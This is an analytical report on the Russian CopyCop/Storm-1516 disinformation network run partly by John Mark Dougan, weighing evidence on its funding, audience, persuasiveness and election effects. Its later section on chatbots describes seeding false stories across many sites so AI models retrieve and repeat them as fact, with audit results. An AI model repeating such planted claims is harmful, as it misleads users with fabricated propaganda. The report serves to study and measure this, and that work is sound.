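An anonymous person gave CORRECTIV access to the files and said that they were incomplete. Bernhard says that CORRECTIV checked samples and compared them with other data where possible, and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that is in the archive. Justin Ling, a columnist for the Toronto Star, found his own exchanges with Dougan there, hundreds of messages covering more than three years. These checks make it very likely that much of the archive is genuine, but they don't directly test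 the payment receipts, and a forger could in principle have hidden false documents among real ones.

The files also don't prove that Khoroshevsky worked for the GRU. Faktenfackel points out that CORRECTIV took this claim from the Washington Post, whose sources were the two unnamed officials. But Lyndell describes him without qualification as a GRU officer.

Almost none of the sites in Recorded Future's first report existed when Khoroshevsky sent the receipts in 2022 and 2023. The receipts are therefore evidence that the CGE paid for Dougan's earlier websites. The case that state money helped pay for the 2024 expansion depends more on the Post's documents.

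Dougan was also in contact with the FSB, Russia's security service. A November 2024 chat with a contact saved as "Vlad FSB" included a proposal to work on Germany, France, Poland and Britain. The Insider identified the contact as Vladislav Yevsyukov, an FSB employee. In June 2026, Dougan recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler.

### How could he be financed and still be broke?

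Hock reports that the CGE financed Dougan's work, while Lyndell writes that he received "virtually no money" for it. Both can be true, because the payments were small and at least some of them went to running websites. In July 2022, Dougan had to show that he had 165,000 roubles in the bank to get a Russian residence permit. He didn't have enough, so a friend he called "oligarch Igor" sent him 70,000 roubles to put in the account temporarily. Three years later, he was complaining about a budget of roughly $3,000 a month. It isn't clear how much of that he could keep.

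The CGE paid Dougan and sometimes told him what to publish, but he was not very obedient and was often on bad terms with his backers. While waiting for Russian citizenship, which he obtained in 2023, he threatened to ask the Chinese embassy for help. In March 2026, he talked about starting a public campaign against Russia's internet regulator, and Korovin warned him that he could end up in prison. The instructions to publish within an hour and to post links on Telegram concerned his work as a war propagandist, not particular articles on CopyCop sites.

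### What does Dougan say?

Dougan's account has changed. In March 2024 he said he owned the new sites, but in October he told the Washington Post he wasn't behind sites such as DCWeekly. He also said that he didn't know Korovin or Khoroshenky, that "no one sends me money for anything", and that the documents must have been fabricated. If the sites were his, he said, he would be "fighting fire with fire" against Western lies.

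In private, however, he sent the Post's article to all his friends and wrote that he loved the photograph, Lyndell found. Although he had called the documents fabricated, he also became convinced that a close friend, the former British soldier Mike Jones, had leaked the information.

By November 2026, Dougan was telling CORRECTIV that he worked for the CGE as an "adviser", which is hard to reconcile with not knowing the man who runs it. He still denied receiving money for DCWeekly and said he had never accepted any from someone named Yuri. Faktenfackel notes that this denial doesn't cover payments from the CGE itself or from other senders. Dougan added that he would gladly take money from the GRU if it offered him any.

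Korovin and Dugin also rejected the Post's findings. Korovin said he was an academic and that most of the claims seemed "absurd and ridiculous", and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU.

### Are CopyCop and Storm-1516 the same operation?

Recorded Future originally used the name CopyCop for a group of websites, while Microsoft used Storm-1516 for a disinformation campaign. The websites and the campaign overlap in the targeted stories, which often appeared on Dougan's sites before or while other accounts and outlets spread them.

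In its September 2025 report, Recorded Future called the network "CopyCop (also known as Storm-1516)". It concluded that Dougan very likely operated the new websites with support from the CGE and the GRU. But it attributed only part of the network's activities to him, judging that the CGE had probably prepared most of the targeted stories, with Dougan making some himself.

Other researchers generally describe Dougan as one part of a larger operation. Despite its headline, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) describes Storm-1516 as "directed in part" by him. In January 2025, according to The Insider, CORRECTIV connected Storm-1516 to the old troll factory and the GRU as well as to Dougan. The Cartier story fits this picture because it had passed through YouTube, West African sites and Russian outlets before DCWeekly ran it.

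The evidence for Dougan's role is weaker for the sites targeting Germany's 2025 election than for the American sites. Recorded Future attributed 94 websites targeting the German election to CopyCop. But Faktenfackel reports that Dougan's publishing program listed no German-language sites, although it did list sites in French, Ukrainian and Swahili. CORRECTIV found no concrete traces of the German influence campaign in the files, and Dougan denies involvement. However, the files are incomplete, and CORRECTIV still thinks the campaign resembles his work.

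Attributing individual videos to Dougan requires the same caution. In October 2024, a fake video accused Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of abusing a former student. US intelligence officials said Russia created it, and NewsGuard suspected that Dougan's network had helped spread it. Eleven days earlier, Dougan had made a similar accusation on a podcast with an anonymous man who claimed to be a former exchange student from Kazakhstan. The podcast connects Dougan to the smear but doesn't establish who made the video.

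## How many people did CopyCop reach, and did it change minds?

The total number of people who saw CopyCop's stories is unknown. A few of its targeted stories got hundreds of thousands of views on social media, and one post seems to have passed a million. The rewritten articles, which made up nearly all of the output, had almost no audience on social media in 2024. An experiment found that DCWeekly's articles could persuade people who were asked to read them, but it did not show that the network changed an election.

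The evidence is strongest that CopyCop published articles, weaker that people saw them, weaker still that readers believed them, and weakest that the articles changed what a government did.

### Why 19,000 articles isn't an audience

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that follows foreign interference, mistook the total of 19,000 articles for a monthly figure, which would come to 228,000 a year. Recorded Future had counted the articles "as of March 2024", which is easy to misread as the number published in March. Even the correct total measures only what the operators produced, so an article that nobody opened adds as much to it as one that reached Congress.

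The Record, a cybersecurity news site, belongs to Recorded Future, so anything it publishes about Insikt Group's research isn't outside confirmation.

Recorded Future had a commercial interest in the subject too. Two of the four recommendations in its May 2024 report involve its own tools, one set for following CopyCop's stories and another for finding websites that imitate a company's address. Three of the four recommendations in the June follow-up and three of the six in the September 2025 report involve its products. The June report also describes how Insikt Group used the company's AI tool to summarise CopyCop's articles, and includes a screenshot of the tool.

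This doesn't make the findings false. Outsiders could check the certificates and the leaked prompts, and the files hacked from Dougan later supported the claim that he ran the sites. In June 2024, Insikt Group also published results that made the network look less threatening, which a company interested only in frightening customers would have left out. General descriptions of the network's success deserve more caution. The May report's summary says the network had begun to attract "significant engagement", but the report gives a view count for only one post.

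### How many views did the targeted stories get?

The May report gives no visitor numbers for the sites. Insikt Group could count the sites that Matomo tracked, but the visitor statistics were behind a login page.

The operators probably valued those statistics. According to Insikt Group, documents the Washington Post saw in February 2024 show Russian influence operators using engagement figures to convince Kremlin decision-makers that their work was effective. This is also a reason to distrust any success the operators report.

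The May report gives only one view count, for a post on X about the London Crier's false story that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House. Several prominent accounts shared the story, and the post passed 250,000 views in 24 hours. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. That person may not have read the post, clicked on the link or believed the story, and one person can account for several views.

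For the Boston Times's cocaine story, the only evidence is a list of outlets that repeated it, including the Russian foreign ministry's journal, Portal Kombat's sites and a website called The Intel Drop. The Italian news site Open debunked the story within four days. A story can look better established than it is when several outlets repeat it, but we can't tell from the list how many people read those outlets. Some of their readers probably distrusted Zelensky already.

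Insikt Group's June report added view counts for two more false stories, both published at the end of May 2024.

| False story | What people viewed | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Zelensky bought Highgrove House | One post on X | Over 250,000 in 24 hours |
| A student, "Samir Hamdaoui", died in French police custody | A social media post sharing the article | Over 1 million |
| The same story | The YouTube video in the article | Over 13,000 |
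| Ursula von der Leyen helped a Russian steel company evade sanctions | The YouTube video in the article | Over 2,700 by early June |

The million views appear to be for a post by Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist known as the Aussie Cossack. But Insikt Group's sentence could also refer to a Telegram post that used the same slogan in another language. Either way, the post had more than 70 times as many views as the video. Most people who saw the claim probably never watched the video on YouTube or visited the CopyCop site.

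Judging by these numbers, a story's reach depended mainly on who shared it. The von der Leyen story featured a deepfaked German journalist and came out less than two weeks before the European elections. Pro-Russian accounts, including Boikov's, promoted it, but its video had only a few thousand views by early June. Insikt Group chose which examples to describe, so the table can't show how well a typical targeted story did.

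The yacht story spread more widely than most. Wack and colleagues write that tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it.

In 2025, Recorded Future rated CopyCop on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published to compare influence operations. Its six categories range from a story that stays within one community on one platform to one that leads to a policy response or a risk of violence. Recorded Future judged that CopyCop's stories routinely reached categories three and four, meaning they spread across several platforms or got into the mainstream media. Some had reached category five, in which celebrities or politicians repeat a story. The scale helps distinguish a successful operation from one whose stories stay mostly within its own network, but it measures how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it. A newspaper article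 debunking a story can also count as a breakout.

### Did anyone read the rewritten articles?

Insikt Group found that, as of early June 2024, CopyCop's AI-generated articles had "little to no amplification on social media", except on one new French site. The human-made stories did significantly better. This was an early measurement, since most of the 120 new sites were less than a month old, and it didn't cover readers who arrived through search engines.

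In January 2025, the operators registered 35 American sites. By September, 29 of them had been republishing rewritten news for more than seven months, and Insikt Group had found no mention of those 29 on social media.

This makes one of the May 2024 report's main conclusions look too strong. Insikt Group wrote that the operators had probably demonstrated "the viability of AI-generated disinformation at scale", given the recent growth in engagement on social media. The operators had certainly shown that a small team could produce articles at scale. But the engagement came from the targeted stories, which Insikt Group described as human-produced, so it is poor evidence that machine-written stories can find an audience.

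A weaker version of the claim is better supported. Insikt Group also predicted that other operations would combine large amounts of AI-generated text with a few human-made stories, and CopyCop had shown that this was cheap and workable. The rewritten articles don't need many readers for this approach to work. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly as a backdrop for the invented stories, and Recorded Future similarly says they added credibility.

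The cocaine story shows how that could help. *International Affairs* began its headline with the name of the Boston Times, so an accusation promoted by Russian outlets appeared to come from an American newspaper. Anyone who looked up the paper would have found a site full of ordinary news. The June report lists other possible uses for the rewritten articles, such as competing with real outlets in search results and making the targeted stories harder for researchers to find.

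It is still uncertain how much the rewritten articles help the invented stories published alongside them. Someone who sees a claim in Boikov's feed may never look at the website, in which case the number of articles on it hardly matters. The rewritten articles may do more to convince editors, bloggers and influencers who want a source to cite. A good test would be to put the same invented story on a full site and an almost empty one, and compare how many people believed or shared it.

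### Could the articles persuade people?

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared articles by foreign propagandists with text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They found that GPT-3's text could be highly persuasive to American survey respondents. When a person edited the prompt or selected the best output, GPT-3's text was sometimes as persuasive as the original propaganda.

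Wack and colleagues applied a similar test to DCWeekly, which had the advantage of being a real operation. They could compare the outlet before and after it began using a language model, a change that coincided with a 2.4-fold rise in daily output.

For the persuasion test, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Because all the articles were about Ukraine, a change in subject matter couldn't explain the result. They recruited 892 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the sample by age, gender and political affiliation. They excluded people who finished in under 90 seconds or failed an attention check, which left 880.

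The researchers read each article and agreed on what its main argument was. Participants read an article and rated how much they agreed with that argument, from 1 to 5. They also rated the credibility of the website.

Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. Using AI didn't make participants less willing to share the articles. So the operators seem to have increased their output without making each article noticeably less convincing.

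That is good evidence about the articles, but much weaker evidence about DCWeekly's influence. Participants were paid to read articles they might never have found or chosen to open. They answered immediately, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted a week or persisted after a conversation with someone who disagreed. Agreeing with an argument in a survey also doesn't mean that someone will change their vote.

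The experiment didn't isolate the effect of invented stories either. The articles were a random selection of the site's Ukraine coverage, nearly all of which came from other outlets. The yacht and Cartier stories relied on forged documents, staged videos and repetition by many accounts. They could be more persuasive than an ordinary slanted article, or less persuasive because fact-checkers can disprove their specific claims.

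Based on their results, Wack and colleagues call for immediate action against AI-assisted propaganda. The results justify concern about the cost of producing it, but its effect on the public also depends on readership. Publishing 2.4 times as many articles won't persuade anyone if nobody reads them. The experiment and the social media evidence are compatible, because the rewritten articles could probably persuade a reader but few people seem to have read them.

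### Do chatbots repeat the stories?

A false story can also reach people through a chatbot that finds it online and repeats it. Recorded Future says that in January 2025 Dougan described this as a deliberate aim. The rewritten articles could matter more here, because a chatbot may use an article that no person has read. It may also find the same story on a CopyCop site, an African news site and a pro-Russian blog, and treat them as three independent sources.

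*Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) is the audit that deals most directly with Dougan's stories. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from his network, using three prompts per story: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and an instruction to produce disinformation. Of the 570 responses, 152 presented the false story as fact and 29 repeated it with a warning, for a combined 31.75%. Another 245 debunked the story, and in the remaining 144 the chatbot didn't answer.

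Several chatbots repeated a story about a Secret Service agent, "Greg Robertson", who had supposedly found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home, and cited two CopyCop sites, the Flagstaff Post and the Houston Post. The Secret Service had no record of any such employee. Another chatbot said that the Chicago Chronicle had "a reputation for accuracy".

But the overall rate doesn't tell an ordinary user how often a chatbot will mislead them. A third of the prompts (190) asked for disinformation outright. Those prompts outnumber the 181 responses that repeated a false story, and Sadeghi doesn't give separate results for each type of prompt. The examples show that chatbots sometimes repeated false stories in response to neutral questions, but not how often. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it licenses data to Microsoft, including for Copilot, one of the chatbots in the test.

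Newer audits cover more than Dougan's network. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked chatbots about a Storm-1516 story that the Moldovan parliament's leader, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reports that six repeated it as fact and that several linked to Portal Kombat's Pravda sites. Claude was one of the six, although its overall error rate of 10% was the lowest in the audit, according to The Decoder.

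NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average for 11 chatbots at more than 28% in January 2026, using ten false claims from the news. Two studies from later in 2026 reached results that at first look contradictory:

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time |
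| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Two language models, questions about Kremlin-aligned claims with little or no mainstream coverage | The models repeated the claims in about 70% of answers |

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either.

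The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites for disinformation, deliberately chose harder cases for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked models about topics with gaps in mainstream coverage, which it calls data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It hadn't, but Russian state-aligned sites said it had, and there was no mainstream coverage. Models that repeated a claim often attributed it to Russia or questioned it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about a fifth of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in about a third.

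The difference in coverage probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. When CopyCop's operators invent a scandal, chatbots are probably most likely to repeat it in the first few days, before any reliable outlet has written about it. Once fact-checkers have responded, chatbots can cite them instead. In Sadeghi's 2024 audit, nearly all the chatbots debunked the yacht story, which the press had covered widely.

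None of these audits measures how many people ask such questions. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. Google has an interest in defending its products, but the objection is fair, because a chatbot's false answer about Igor Grosu misleads only the people who ask about him.

### Did it affect elections?

Five months before the 2024 American election, Recorded Future's Insikt Group expected AI-generated articles to have less impact on the election than targeted stories. It thought networks relying on large amounts of AI text were "unlikely to garner significant attention". This was a forecast rather than a measurement of what voters saw, but it is notable because Recorded Future sells protection against such networks.

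In Germany, the campaign used fake news sites and manipulated videos before the 2025 federal election. Hock reports that it tried to stir up voters again in 2026, before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. He writes that a network of influencers gave it significant reach in some cases, but he doesn't give a figure, so it's hard to judge whether the stories reached many German voters or mostly people who already followed those influencers.

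Storm-1516 was active again before the American midterm elections in November 2026. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) describes fake videos that accused three Democratic Senate candidates, James Talarico, Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson, of sexual assault or violence. Some of the videos dubbed synthetic voices over real local news broadcasts. YAC News is a small outlet with a strong political stance. It treats CopyCop as a separate network that hosts many of Storm-1516's fakes, so these videos aren't necessarily Dougan's work.

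YAC News also reports that VIGINUM, the French agency, counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, about 20 of which targeted elections in Europe and the United States. Like the figure of 19,000 articles, this count measures effort rather than how many people were reached or persuaded.

Even accurate view counts wouldn't show whether the stories changed votes. People who follow pro-Russian influencers may already oppose the candidates the stories attack, so researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the stories.

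The yacht story probably came closest to having a political effect, because it entered the debate in Congress over aid to Ukraine. Members who repeated it gave it an audience that DCWeekly could not have reached alone. But a politician who already opposed the aid could have used the story as an argument without being persuaded by it. To show that it affected policy, someone would have to find a member whose vote it changed.
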